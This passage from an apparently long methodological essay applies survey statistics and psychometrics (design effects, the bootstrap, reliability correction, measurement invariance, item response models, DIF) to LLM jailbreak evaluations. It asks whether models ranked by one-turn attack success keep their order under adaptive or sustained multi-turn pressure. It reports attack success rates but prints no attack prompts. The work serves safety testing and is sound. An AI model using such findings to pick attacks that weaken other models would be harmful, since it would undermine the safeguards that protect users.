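1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

The formula gives a margin of about ±3.9 points for GPT-5.4's adaptive rate of 24.68%, based on about 466 attacks. Conley and Chang use the same formula for their margins, counting each attack as a trial.

But the attacks came about 4.8 to a conversation. A model that has given way once in a conversation may be more likely to do so again, in which case the fifth attack adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. They multiply the variance by a *design effect*,

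1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of trials per cluster and r is the correlation between trials in the same cluster. Conley and Chang don't report r. If it were 0.3, the design effect would be 1 + 3.8 × 0.3 = 2.14, and the margin would grow by the square root of that, to ±5.7 points. The 466 attacks would be worth about 218 independent ones. In the worst case, where all the attacks in a conversation have the same result, only the 97 or so conversations per model count, and the margin is ±8.6.

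A difference between two rates has a wider margin of error than either rate. Conley and Chang suggest holding back a new release if the attack success rate for any of the three riskiest attack methods or content types rises by more than 3 points. They chose 3 because the largest one-turn margin in their data is ±2.11, but the difference between two rates with that margin has a margin of ±2.98. The rule also applies to subsets of the prompts, which have even wider margins, so it would hold back some releases that hadn't changed.

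### Testing one pair

A buyer choosing between two models cares more about how those two compare than about ρ. To show that the pair changes order, a tester needs good evidence that the models differ on both tests, in opposite directions, so one clear difference and one near-tie are not enough. The table applies this standard to four pairs from Cisco's data, assuming a correlation of 0.3 within conversations. Each figure is the first model's success rate minus the second's, in percentage points.

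| Pair | One-turn difference | Adaptive difference | Reversal shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini | −6.9 ± 1.5 | +12.5 ± 7.2 | Yes |
| Nova 2 Lite and GPT-5.4 | +31.3 ± 2.2 | −16.8 ± 6.8 | Yes |
| Nova 2 Lite and Claude Opus 4.5 | +31.9 ± 2.2 | −3.3 ± 5.5 | No |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 | −2.0 ± 1.2 | +1.2 ± 8.0 | No |

Nova 2 Lite's rise to first place under adaptive attack is the study's most striking result, but the data don't establish that it is safer than Claude Opus 4.5 there. They do show that the large gap between the two models in one-turn tests nearly or entirely disappears.

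Fifteen models form 105 pairs, and a researcher who looks through all of them will find some reversals by luck. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the usual 5% threshold by the number of pairs, which gives about 0.05%. The Nova 2 Lite and GPT-5.4 pair passes easily. The GPT-5.4 and Mini pair passes narrowly, and would fail if the correlation within conversations were much higher than 0.3. A researcher who chose a pair before seeing the data would not need the correction.

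A careful report of the first row might read: "On Cisco's prompts, single requests succeeded less often against GPT-5.4 than against GPT-5.4 Mini, but adaptive attacks succeeded more often." This wording rightly leaves the cause open, since the two sets of prompts probably had different goals.

### The bootstrap

Those margins rest on formulas and an invented correlation. With one row per reply, a tester can drop both and use the *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the study's own data:

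1. Draw as many goals as the study has, at random and with replacement, so that some goals appear twice and others not at all. Use the same draw for every model and both tests.
2. For each goal drawn, draw its conversations or fresh attempts in the same way, keeping every conversation whole.
3. Recalculate all the rates, the two rankings, ρ, τ and the difference for each pair.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of each result as its interval.

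Sharing the draw of goals across models matters because a goal that is hard for one model to resist is often hard for the others. With separate draws, one model might get an easier set than another, which would make the differences look less certain than they are. Keeping conversations whole accounts for the correlation within each conversation, as the design effect does, but without a guess at r.

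Each bootstrap data set contains the noise of the original study plus the noise of redrawing, so near-tied models swap ranks too often and ρ tends to come out lower than in the original data. The average ρ across draws is therefore a poor estimate of the true agreement. The intervals for individual differences are less affected.

Resampling goals in the bootstrap shows how the ranking might change with other goals of the same kind, but not with other attackers, judges or model settings. Resampling models as well would support a claim about models in general, but with 15 models from five developers the interval would be very wide.

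### Correcting for unreliable scores

Noise pulls correlations towards zero. Even if two tests measured exactly the same thing, their scores would not correlate perfectly, because each has its own errors. A test's *reliability* is the share of the variance between models' scores that comes from real differences between the models. It is also the correlation to expect between two independent runs of the test. Charles Spearman, after whom ρ is named, worked out how to correct for it:

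corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If two tests have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the highest correlation one could expect to observe between them is √0.72, or about 0.85. An observed correlation of 0.73 is therefore closer to full agreement than it looks. Correcting it for the tests' unreliability gives 0.73/√0.72, or about 0.86.

A tester can estimate reliability by correlating the models' scores from two runs of the test on different goals of the same kind, or from two random halves of the goals in a single run. Half a test is less reliable than a whole one, so the tester needs to adjust the correlation r between halves to 2r/(1 + r). For example, a correlation of 0.82 between halves implies a reliability of 0.90 for the whole test.

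The correction is exact only for ordinary (Pearson) correlations, and only if the errors on the two tests are unrelated to each other and to the true scores. For rank correlations it is a rough guide. If a judge is too harsh on one model in both tests, the errors are related and the tests seem to agree more than they do. Low reliabilities can also push the corrected figure above 1, the highest possible correlation. With reliabilities of 0.7 for both tests, it is 1.04.

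The values of 0.9 and 0.8 are only illustrative. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*, the source of the 0.73 correlation, reports enough data for a better estimate. On its one-turn track, the 13 models' means have a standard deviation of about 0.52, and the published intervals for the two track leaders imply a sampling error of about 0.05. On the conversation track, the figures are 0.87 and 0.13. These give reliabilities of about 0.99 and 0.98, and a corrected correlation of 0.74, so the choice of items explains almost none of the disagreement. The disagreement could still come from different kinds of item on the two tracks, a judge that treats some models differently, or a real difference in what the tracks measure.

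The benchmark's researchers also report a p-value of 0.0045 for their correlation. This is evidence that the two rankings are related, as expected, but it doesn't test whether the rankings agree less than two runs of the same test would.

### Saturated tests

A test is *saturated* when nearly every model scores close to the maximum. The real differences between models shrink, but the noise remains, so reliability falls. Suppose the models' true failure rates average 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. With one reply to each of 200 goals, the sampling error is about one percentage point, twice that standard deviation. The test's reliability is then about 0.2, and it would correlate at only about 0.45 with a perfect measure of the same trait. With 2,006 goals, the reliability would be about 0.72 and the correlation about 0.85.

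Capability tests show the same compression. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the top five coding models score within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, while their scores on a reasoning test span 9.1 points. A low correlation between the two tests among those five models would be weak evidence that coding and reasoning are different abilities.

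One-turn safety tests are especially prone to saturation, since most recent models refuse most plain requests. If a saturated one-turn test ranks models differently from a test under sustained pressure, the one-turn ranking may contain little information. A researcher can check by adding harder single requests that more of the models fail. If the rankings then agree more closely, saturation caused much of the disagreement.

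### How well a one-turn test agrees with itself

Agreement between a one-turn test and sustained pressure means little until we know how consistent the one-turn test's results are when it is repeated. Individual verdicts can change with the sampling settings. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the prompts got a refusal under some combinations but not others.

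Overall jailbreak rates move much less than individual verdicts, because changes in opposite directions cancel. Zhang and colleagues found only moderate agreement between a model's verdicts at different settings (κ between 0.48 and 0.76), yet for eight of their models the overall rate varied by just 0.3 to 1.5 points across settings. Variation that small would not change the order of models ten points apart, but it might change the order of the six models with Cisco's lowest one-turn rates, which span less than 1.5 points.

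Even the way a server groups requests can change a verdict. Kadadekar (2026) used vLLM, a common program for running models, to retest 55 cases that had looked sensitive to this grouping. The verdict flipped again in 22 of them, and a setting that makes replies independent of the grouping removed all 22 flips. A separate test found no effect on the overall refusal rate, though it could have missed an effect smaller than 4.7 points.

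A study can run the one-turn test twice, with the same settings and number of replies, and use the correlation between the runs as a baseline. If the two runs correlate at 0.95 with each other but each correlates at about 0.70 with the sustained test, sampling noise in the one-turn test is not the main reason for the lower correlation. Noise in the sustained test could be the main reason, so the study needs to repeat that test too. Bootstrapping the difference between the correlations shows whether the 0.25 gap is larger than chance would explain.

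Comparing model rankings across different one-turn tests gives a looser baseline for judging a rank difference. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks and found that their rankings reversed from one benchmark to another.

### Reversals from test settings alone

Two researchers can also rank models differently even when they use the same questions. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested three open-weight models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, on five benchmarks for truthfulness, social bias, hate speech and overcautious refusal. They varied the wording of the instructions, the randomness of the replies, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the scoring method. They used 48 combinations of these settings on four of the benchmarks and 12 on CrowS-Pairs, a bias test.

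For each pair of models, they counted the combinations that favoured one model and those that favoured the other. The pair's flip rate is the smaller count divided by the number of combinations. It is 0 if no two combinations put the pair in opposite orders, and at most 0.5.

| Benchmark | Highest flip rate for any pair | Orders of the three models that occurred, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.479 | 5 |
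| BBQ | 0.438 | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 0.354 | 5 |
| XSTest | 0.292 | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.250 | 3 |

On XSTest, a tester could get any of the six possible rankings of the three models by choosing the settings. Only one of the six required the setting that made replies most random.

Part of the TruthfulQA result comes from mixing two scoring methods. One scores the answer the model writes, and the other checks which of the listed answers the model assigns the highest probability. The highest flip rate falls from 0.479 to 0.361 with written answers only, and to zero with probabilities only. On XSTest, scoring only written answers raises the highest flip rate to 0.361, so mixed scoring methods can't explain the reversals there.

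Like ranks, the flip rate ignores the size of a difference. Two equally good models would have a flip rate near 0.5 if tiny changes decided each verdict, and Li and colleagues say their measure shows that reversals exist, not how large they are. The study also covers only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none of its five benchmarks tests jailbreaks or conversations, so it can't show how much settings matter for attacks on today's leading models.

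The one-turn and sustained tests need the same settings, including the temperature. Repeating the comparison under a few reasonable settings, chosen in advance, is a stronger check. If two models swap ranks under all of them, that is much better evidence of a real difference than a swap that appears only under the settings a researcher happened to pick.

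## Testing whether one trait lies behind both scores

If the rankings still reverse after repeated runs and changed settings, the two tests may measure different traits, or something in the second test may put certain models at a disadvantage. Psychometricians faced this problem when groups of people got different scores on ability tests, and they test for *measurement invariance* to separate differences in the trait from differences in how the test works for each group.

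### Equal traits, equal chances

The usual definition comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, who credits it to Mellenbergh. Let θ be the trait, x a score and v the test-taker's group. A test is invariant if

F(x | θ, v) = F(x | θ)

where F is the probability distribution of scores and the bar means "given". Once we know someone's trait, their group tells us nothing more about what they will score. Groups can still have different average scores, provided the whole difference comes from the trait.

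Meredith's own example fails this condition. He fitted a model with three underlying abilities to the scores of 86 women and 71 men on 12 cognitive tests. Women and men with the same abilities still scored differently on some tests, including one of general knowledge. Meredith attributed the difference on that test to the men in the sample having more education.

A test can also be invariant across one set of groups but not across a finer one. Meredith points out that invariance between the sexes doesn't guarantee invariance once each sex is divided by age. Similarly, single requests and scripted conversations might measure one trait while adaptive conversations measure something else.

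Researchers usually check for invariance in stages, starting from a simple model of each item's score:

score on item i = α_i + λ_i θ + ε_i

The loading λ_i is how much the score rises with the trait θ, and the intercept α_i is the expected score when θ is zero. The residual ε_i is the part of the score that the other two terms don't explain. Each level in the table also includes the requirements of the levels above it.

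| Level | What must be the same | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The number of traits and which items depend on each | Saying that the tests have the same structure |
| Metric | The loadings | Studying whether test-takers keep their order, and what the trait correlates with |
| Scalar | The intercepts | Comparing average levels of the trait |
| Strict | The variance of the residuals | Treating equal traits as equal chances of passing a cutoff |

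Meredith calls the last two levels strong and strict factorial invariance, and argues that fair selection requires strict invariance. If two groups of applicants are equally qualified but one group's scores vary more, a high cutoff will let more of that group pass by luck.

For pass/fail items, the discrimination parameter a corresponds to the loading. Equal loadings and intercepts mean that each item has the same a and difficulty b in both groups.

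### The same models on both tests

Meredith's definition compares separate groups of people. In a safety study, the same models take both tests, like a class that takes a written exam and then an oral one. Wu, Li and Zumbo include this case, listing "the same respondents across time" among the groups to which the theory applies.

When a test is repeated, the meaning of an item may change from one occasion to the next. *Testing Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Dutch PSS-10, MBI-ES, and PANAS* cites research in which several widely used depression scales did not measure the same thing in the same way over time. A patient's lower score could then reflect recovery or a change in how the questions work.

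The level of invariance a researcher needs depends on the claim. *Developmental Dynamics of General and School-Subject-Specific Components of Academic Self-Concept, Academic Interest* states that metric invariance, which requires stable loadings, is enough for studying whether people keep their rank order. In *Psychological and Behavioral Pathways from Perceived Teacher Support to School Belonging*, for example, researchers surveyed vocational students three times and found stable loadings but not consistently stable intercepts. They then studied how the traits were related and did not compare average levels over time. A safety researcher with similar results could study the order of models without claiming to know how much safety they had lost on average.

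Using the same goals in both formats can also make the two tests seem more alike than they are. An AI model may have an odd weakness on one goal that shows up in both tests, and a statistical model without a separate term for that weakness will attribute it to the general trait. In studies of people, researchers usually let an item's residuals correlate between occasions, as *Validation of the Multicultural Personality Questionnaire Short Form (MPQ-SF)* does. The equivalent for a safety study is an extra term for each pairing of model and goal, shared by both formats.

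### Proof that one trait gives one ranking

Suppose a test has n items, and let P_i(θ) be the chance that a model with trait θ passes item i. The model's expected score is

(1/n) × [P_1(θ) + P_2(θ) + … + P_n(θ)]

Suppose that every P_i rises with θ, and that model A has a higher θ than model B. Model A is then more likely to pass every item, so its expected score is higher. The same is true of a second test with completely different items, as long as their pass probabilities also rise with θ. The two tests must therefore rank models in the same order by expected score, however hard either test is.

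The proof doesn't require the logistic curve or equal discriminations. The items needn't be independent either, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. An item can also be a whole conversation. If a higher θ lowers the hazard at every turn, it raises the chance of surviving them all. The rankings can differ only through a tie, which happens if two models with different traits are both certain to pass or fail every item.

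A reliable reversal therefore shows that at least one of the proof's assumptions is false. Besides a single trait, these include:

- **Rising curves.** A test that rewards answering harmless requests may have falling curves, because a stricter model does worse on it. An average over two constructs, like the static leaderboard in *SSP-Bench*, can also break this assumption.
- **Equal judge error.** A judge whose TPR is above its FPR keeps models in order if both rates are the same for every model. If the rates differ between models, the judge alone can reverse the order.
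- **Equal attack.** An adaptive attacker that happens to suit one model's weaknesses is giving that model a harder test.

The crossing between models A and B under repeated fresh attempts also fits this result. A single trait with rising curves can't explain both models' scores, because one model is safer on 5% of the goals and the other is safer on the remaining 95%.

The converse doesn't hold, because two tests can rank models identically without being invariant. Suppose three models have traits of 2, 1 and 0, and sustained pressure makes every item harder by 1.5. With a = 1 and b = 0, their chances of a safe result under pressure should be 0.62, 0.38 and 0.18. If pressure also lowers the second model's trait by 0.5 and the third's by 1, the chances become 0.62, 0.27 and 0.08. The order stays the same, but a model's one-turn trait no longer determines its chance of a safe result under pressure.

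### Common pressure and model-specific shifts

An equation that Zhang and colleagues developed to compare languages can separate these effects. With sustained pressure in place of a second language, the chance that model j gives a safe result on item i is

P(safe) = σ(a_i[(θ_j + δ_j) − (b_i + γ + τ_i)])

Here γ is the effect of pressure common to all models and items, τ_i is the extra effect on item i, and δ_j is the shift specific to model j. All three are zero in the one-turn test, which leaves the ordinary item response curve.

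To see which of them can change the order of two models, subtract the brackets for models A and B on the same item:

(θ_A − θ_B) + (δ_A − δ_B)

The difficulty, γ, and τ_i all cancel, so only δ can reverse the order. If A starts ahead, B overtakes it when δ_B − δ_A is greater than θ_A − θ_B. The table gives an example with a = 1 and b = 0.

| Condition | Model A (θ = 1.0) | Model B (θ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
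| One request | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Pressure, γ = 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| The same, on an item with τ = 1 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| γ = 1.5 and τ = 0, with δ = −1 for model A only | 0.18 | 0.27 |

Although γ can't reverse the expected order, it can make the order hard to detect. With γ = 5, the two models would be safe 1.8% and 1.1% of the time, and a small sample could easily rank them in the wrong order.

The data can't determine γ and δ separately without a further constraint. Adding 1 to γ and to every δ leaves all the predictions unchanged, so no data can show whether pressure made every item harder or every model weaker. The usual solution is to set the average δ across the tested models to zero. A model with a δ of zero then weakens by the average amount, and adding or removing models shifts the other models' δ values by the same constant.

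The equation also assumes that each item's slope, a, is the same for every model. Meredith describes one way this can fail. He treats a pass/fail result as a hidden continuous score that either reaches a cutoff or doesn't. If one group's hidden scores vary more, its chance of passing rises less steeply with the trait. A model with unusually erratic replies would likewise have a flatter curve. Suppose model B's slope were 0.25 instead of 1. It would be safe 53% of the time on a single request and 44% under pressure, against 73% and 38% for model A, so the order would reverse even without δ. A one-turn test with both easy and hard items can reveal this, because a model with a flatter curve does relatively badly on the easy items and relatively well on the hard ones.

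### Estimated shifts in medical conversations

*TAF-MED* reports first-turn and any-turn rates for the same 500 scripts, so its results allow a rough estimate of δ. If we treat all the scripts as a single item with a = 1 and b = 0, a model's θ is the log-odds of a safe first reply, ln((1 − p)/p), where p is its first-turn unsafe rate. Applying the same formula to the any-turn rate gives θ + δ − γ. The log-odds fall by an average of 2.33 from the first value to the second, and we use this average as the estimate of γ.

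| Model | θ | δ | Place, first turn → any turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 1.75 | +1.18 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.64 | +0.73 | 2 → 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.39 | +0.59 | 3 → 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.36 | −0.08 | 4 → 4 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 1.11 | −0.64 | 5 → 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.06 | −2.27 | 6 → 8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.67 | +0.22 | 7 → 5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.20 | +0.27 | 8 → 7 |

Three of the four safest models at the first turn also have the largest positive shifts, so pressure mostly widens the gaps at the top without changing the order. The rank correlation of 0.88 doesn't reflect these wider gaps because it measures only order. Gemini 2.5 Pro has by far the largest negative shift. It starts 1.26 ahead of Llama 4 Maverick, but its shift is 2.54 lower, so it finishes behind.

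That reversal is unlikely to be luck. Gemini's unsafe rate is 29.2 points lower than Llama's at the first turn (margin of error 5.8), but 6.6 points higher when an unsafe response at any turn counts (margin of error 2.9). Both differences pass a Bonferroni correction for all 28 pairs of models. Every model also faced the same scripted attack. A judge that rated Gemini slightly more harshly could still account for the 6.6-point gap. Such a judge is less likely to explain the 16.4-point any-turn gap between Gemini and GPT-5.4 Mini, but their first-turn difference is too small to pass the correction.

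A model can have a large negative δ without giving way to persistence, because the any-turn rate allows it three chances to fail. The effect of the extra chances depends on how the model's weakness is spread across goals. Five fresh attempts per goal would show how much of Gemini's shift comes from having more chances and how much from the conversation.

### Embretson's model of ability and change

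Psychometricians have long had a model for test-takers who change by different amounts. Embretson (1991), in *A Multidimensional Latent Trait Model for Measuring Learning and Change*, gives each person an initial ability and one or more "modifiabilities", which represent individual differences in change. On the kth occasion, the chance of passing item i is

σ(θ_j1 + θ_j2 + … + θ_jk − b_i)

where θ_j1 is person j's initial ability and each later term is the change added on that occasion. With two occasions, this is nearly the same as the equation with δ. The second term combines γ and δ_j, so its average is the common effect of pressure and the differences between models are the model-specific shifts. Embretson gives all the items on one occasion the same discrimination, which leaves fewer quantities to estimate and suits a study with few models.

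Her model also suits three of the four conditions proposed earlier for a new study. A single attempt depends only on θ_j1, and fresh attempts and scripted conversations each add a term. The model fits adaptive conversations less well because the attacker changes the messages instead of adding to the script.

Embretson wanted to solve old problems in measuring change, one of which is that a difference in raw scores depends on the starting score. A drop of 1.5 in log-odds takes a model with a 73% chance of a safe reply down to 38%, but a model with a 98% chance only down to 92%. In Cisco's data, GPT-5.4's attack success rate rose by 22 points between the one-turn and adaptive tests and Gemini 3 Pro's rose by 55, but the two changes are almost the same in log-odds.

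| Model | One-turn → adaptive ASR | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% → 24.68% | +21.9 | 2.45 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% → 73.35% | +55.3 | 2.52 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% → 43.47% | +19.5 | 0.89 |

GPT-5.4's attack success rate rose by about as many percentage points as Grok's and far fewer than Gemini's, but on the scale of the item response curve, GPT-5.4 and Gemini weakened equally and Grok much less. Cisco's two tests probably had different goals, so these changes can't be attributed to persistence, but they show why percentage-point increases are a poor guide to δ. Percentage points still matter to buyers, who care how many attacks succeed.

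### Fitting one trait and two

A researcher with item-level data can test for model-specific shifts directly:

1. For each model, goal and condition, count how many of about ten replies or conversations were safe.
2. Fit a one-trait model, in which each model has the same θ in both formats but each item can have a different difficulty in each.
3. Fit a two-trait model that is identical except for δ_j. The second trait is θ_j + δ_j, the model's resistance under pressure.
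4. Set aside a random fifth of the model–goal pairs from the sustained condition, fit both versions to the rest, and compare how well they predict the results set aside.
5. Estimate the correlation between the two traits, with an interval.

The fourth step is necessary because a version with more traits nearly always fits better on the data it was fitted to. The comparison uses the logarithm of the probability that each version gave to the observed results. Suppose the one-trait version predicts a safe reply with probability 0.38 when the true figure is 0.18, as for model A with δ = −1. Over 100 replies, the two-trait version should then score about 9 higher, which means it gave the observed results about 8,000 (e^9) times the probability that the one-trait version did.

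Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on the one-turn benchmarks described earlier. They fitted versions with one to four traits to 134 models' results on 5,055 items, then measured how well each version predicted the results of models left out of the fitting. The last column below gives the typical probability per result (the geometric mean), calculated from their totals.

| Traits | Held-out log-likelihood | Gain from the extra trait | Typical probability given to the actual result |
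|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −281,521 | | 66.0% |
| 2 | −266,803 | 14,718 | 67.4% |
| 3 | −260,009 | 6,794 | 68.1% |
| 4 | −257,724 | 2,286 | 68.4% |

The second trait is clearly needed, though it improves each individual prediction only slightly. Whether more traits are needed depends on which standard criterion for penalising complexity is used. The BIC is best with two traits, while the AIC was still improving at four.

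Leaving out whole models makes sense with 134 models. With 15 or 20, setting aside model–goal pairs wastes less data, but it tests only whether a model's results on some goals help predict its results on others. Zhang and colleagues found that the choice of what to set aside matters. They scored predictions by how often a safe result got a higher predicted probability than an unsafe one. When they set aside random results, their predictive model scored 0.939 and the best simple baseline 0.894. When they set aside all the models from one developer, their predictive model scored 0.834, and a plain table of average results for each prompt and language scored 0.863. Knowing how existing models shift is therefore not much help with a new developer's models, whose δ has to be measured.

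The correlation in the last step is easier to interpret as the share of model pairs whose order differs between the two traits. If θ and δ are independent and normally distributed, and k is the standard deviation of δ divided by that of θ, the correlation is 1/√(1 + k²) and the share is arctan(k)/π.

| Spread of δ relative to θ (k) | Correlation between the traits | Pairs that change order |
|---|---|---|
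| 0.25 | 0.97 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 35% |

Even with a correlation as high as 0.89, the two tests rank about one in seven pairs of models in opposite orders. Many of those pairs will have similar scores.

Finding that two traits predict better than one doesn't show what the second trait is. Meredith argues that biased items are probably biased because they also measure traits the test's designers never meant to measure. For example, a long conversation may depend on a model's ability to keep track of earlier messages, and a weaker model might look safer because it loses track of them. Unequal judge error could also look like a second trait, so a researcher needs to correct for it before fitting any statistical model.

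### Two factor studies and their limits

Neither of the two largest studies of this kind, by Zhang and colleagues and by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, tested sustained pressure. Their findings about the number of traits therefore concern different kinds of harm, languages and benchmarks.

Zhang and colleagues found mainly one factor across 18 types of harm. Its eigenvalue, a measure of how much variation a factor accounts for, was 7.37 times that of the next factor. They had decided in advance that a ratio above 3 would justify using a single trait. On a second dataset, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline. The type of harm explained little beyond the single trait, since the remaining correlation between two prompts about the same type averaged only 0.027.

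In the same data, safety also shifts between languages, by large amounts that differ from model to model. Most models from OpenAI and Anthropic were less safe outside English than their English results would suggest, while those from xAI and DeepSeek were safer. In 22 of the 61 configurations, English was the least safe of the ten languages. Grok models without reasoning gave unsafe replies to 35.4% of the English prompts and 18.8% of the Bengali ones. One factor can therefore dominate a test across topics while δ still varies between models when the format changes. Sustained pressure could also affect models by different amounts, so the single factor is not evidence that one-turn rankings will hold.

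These shifts give a rough idea of what to expect under sustained pressure. Across models, the standard deviation was 0.70 for θ and 0.38 for δ, so k is 0.54. By the formulas above, the trait in English and the trait in another language would correlate at about 0.88, and 16% of pairs would change order. Nobody knows whether shifts under sustained pressure are larger or smaller.

Zhang and colleagues also tried each of the other nine languages as the baseline instead of English. The resulting rankings of the models by θ had an average correlation of 0.88. A researcher studying sustained pressure could equally use the sustained test as the baseline, since neither baseline gives a model's "real" safety. That choice would swap the two traits and reverse the sign of every δ.

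Of the three factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found, refusal strictness correlated with contextual harm (0.65) but hardly at all with truthfulness (0.01). AHB, a benchmark that tests whether models still refuse harmful requests written in unusual styles, belongs to the same factor as HarmBench, whose requests are plainer. This is some evidence that refusing stylistically disguised requests doesn't depend on a separate trait, though refusing requests that are repeated or built up to over several turns might.

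The third factor may partly reflect how the benchmarks were scored. The two benchmarks that define it, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are the only ones of the eight scored by string matching, which looks for set phrases in a reply. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but they ended up in different factors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't cleanly decide between two and three dimensions, and describe their factor names as summaries, "not necessarily validated constructs". If a study used one judge for single requests and another for conversations, a difference between the judges could similarly look like two separate traits in the models.

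Even a single benchmark may measure more than one thing. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) therefore examines whether one dimension accounts for models' passes and failures on HarmBench.

### Few models, close relatives and no clear population

Two models are enough to refute the hypothesis that both scores rise with a single trait, provided the models reliably swap order between the tests and the judge and the attack are fair to both. Estimating the correlation between two traits takes many more models. With 15 models, an estimated correlation of 0.90 has a 95% interval of about 0.72 to 0.97, even before allowing for error in each model's θ. With 134 models, the interval would be 0.86 to 0.93. A small study can therefore show that a one-turn ranking fails for particular models, but not how often such failures happen.

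Models from the same developer also tend to shift together. They did in Cisco's data, and in Zhang and colleagues' data the shifts between languages were largely similar within each company. Estimating an average δ for each developer, as well as a δ for each model, shows whether the evidence for a second trait comes from several developers or from one.

A deeper objection is that language models don't form a population the way adults or schoolchildren do. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) asked what a representative sample of models would be. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many derive from a few pre-trained ones. They also argue that researchers can't assume invariance between models, because developers fine-tune them on different data and to different degrees.

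This objection counts against general claims, such as "the two traits correlate at 0.8 in language models", because that figure depends on which models are in the study. It counts much less against claims about named models. If GPT-5.4 Mini has a higher δ than GPT-5.4 on a stated set of goals, that is true whatever population they belong to. The proof about rankings doesn't depend on a population either.

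Sühr and colleagues mainly criticize the use of human tests on AI. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may return a number although the robot has no pulse. There is good evidence for their concern. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in an earlier study, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023). The models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted, and their answers did not show the five separate factors found in people. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports similar results from other research. Scores on statements worded in opposite directions correlated at −0.69 to −0.82 in people and +0.61 to +0.81 in language models. A tendency to respond in one way, whatever the statement, explained 9–16% of the variance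 in people and 81–90% in the models.

Safety tests have a similar bias, since a model that refuses nearly everything will do well on any test that contains only harmful requests. Adding harmless requests, as XSTest does, exposes a habit of refusing, just as reversed statements expose a habit of agreeing.

But applying psychometric methods to safety tests differs from giving a chatbot a personality questionnaire. The items are requests that people actually make of models, and a refusal needn't mean what it would mean in a person. Sühr and colleagues themselves recommend building tests specifically for AI and checking them with psychometric methods, including tests of invariance. *GYROval* describes a dispute among cross-cultural researchers, some of whom consider strict invariance too demanding, while others reply that ignoring violations distorts conclusions. Exact invariance between one-turn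 tests and sustained pressure is also unlikely, so estimating the size of δ is more informative than testing whether it is zero.

Their argument still gives a reason for caution in interpreting θ. They point out that benchmark scores may correlate just because they all reflect the amount of computing power used in training. A common factor in safety scores could similarly reflect how much effort each developer put into safety, even if each model handles different harms in separate ways. Zhang and colleagues infer from their single factor that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism. They also cite research on models' internal workings that supports this conclusion. That research is stronger evidence, because a pattern across models can't show how any one model works.

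AI researchers can test this more directly than psychologists can, because they can change the test-taker. A developer could train a copy of a model to keep refusing when a user persists, without extra training on single requests, and then run both tests on the original and the copy. If the copy did better under sustained pressure but no better on single requests, the two scores would depend at least partly on different things in that model. The one-turn test would have to include requests hard enough that the original sometimes failed, since a model that refuses every request has no room to improve.

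## Finding the test items on which comparable models differ

The model-specific shift, δ, describes how a model's resistance changes under sustained pressure across a whole test. Two models can have the same δ even if one weakens slightly on every goal and the other weakens sharply on a few. Researchers can look for those few goals with methods for detecting differential item functioning (DIF), which match test-takers on the trait being measured and check whether groups still differ on a single item.

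### Format DIF and family DIF

In a study of one-turn tests and sustained pressure, differential item functioning (DIF) could refer to two comparisons. *Format DIF* concerns the same models on two versions of one item. It exists if moving a goal from a single request to a conversation makes it harder or easier by more than the average effect of the move. *Family DIF* concerns different models on one item. It exists if models from different developers hold firm at different rates in a given conversation despite having the same one-turn trait level.

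In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) measured the equivalent of format DIF for translation. They gave about 100 small open models the same maths questions in 11 languages and the same general-knowledge questions in seven. After allowing for each language's overall difficulty, they found that 48.3% of the maths items and 31.8% of the knowledge items were significantly harder or easier than in English. The average shift on the maths items was 1.14 in log-odds, enough to raise a 50% chance of a correct answer to 76%.

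Even shifts that large can't reverse the expected order of two models, because format DIF corresponds to τ, which cancels when we compare two models on the same item. A tester can use format DIF to see which goals persistence affects most. Family DIF can change the order of models because it puts some at a disadvantage that equally resistant models don't share.

### The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio

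The Mantel–Haenszel method sorts test-takers into bands with similar scores and compares groups only within each band. In an invented example, a tester has 120 models from two families, R (the reference group) and F (the focal group). The bands are based on scores from a one-turn test, and the item is one scripted conversation.

| One-turn band | R holds firm | R gives in | F holds firm | F gives in | Odds ratio |
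|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 2.67 |
| Middle | 14 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 3.50 |
| High | 18 | 2 | 14 | 6 | 3.86 |

The odds ratio in each row is R's odds of holding firm divided by F's. To combine the rows, let A and B be the numbers of R models that hold firm and give in, C and D the same numbers for F, and N the total in the band. The common odds ratio is

α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

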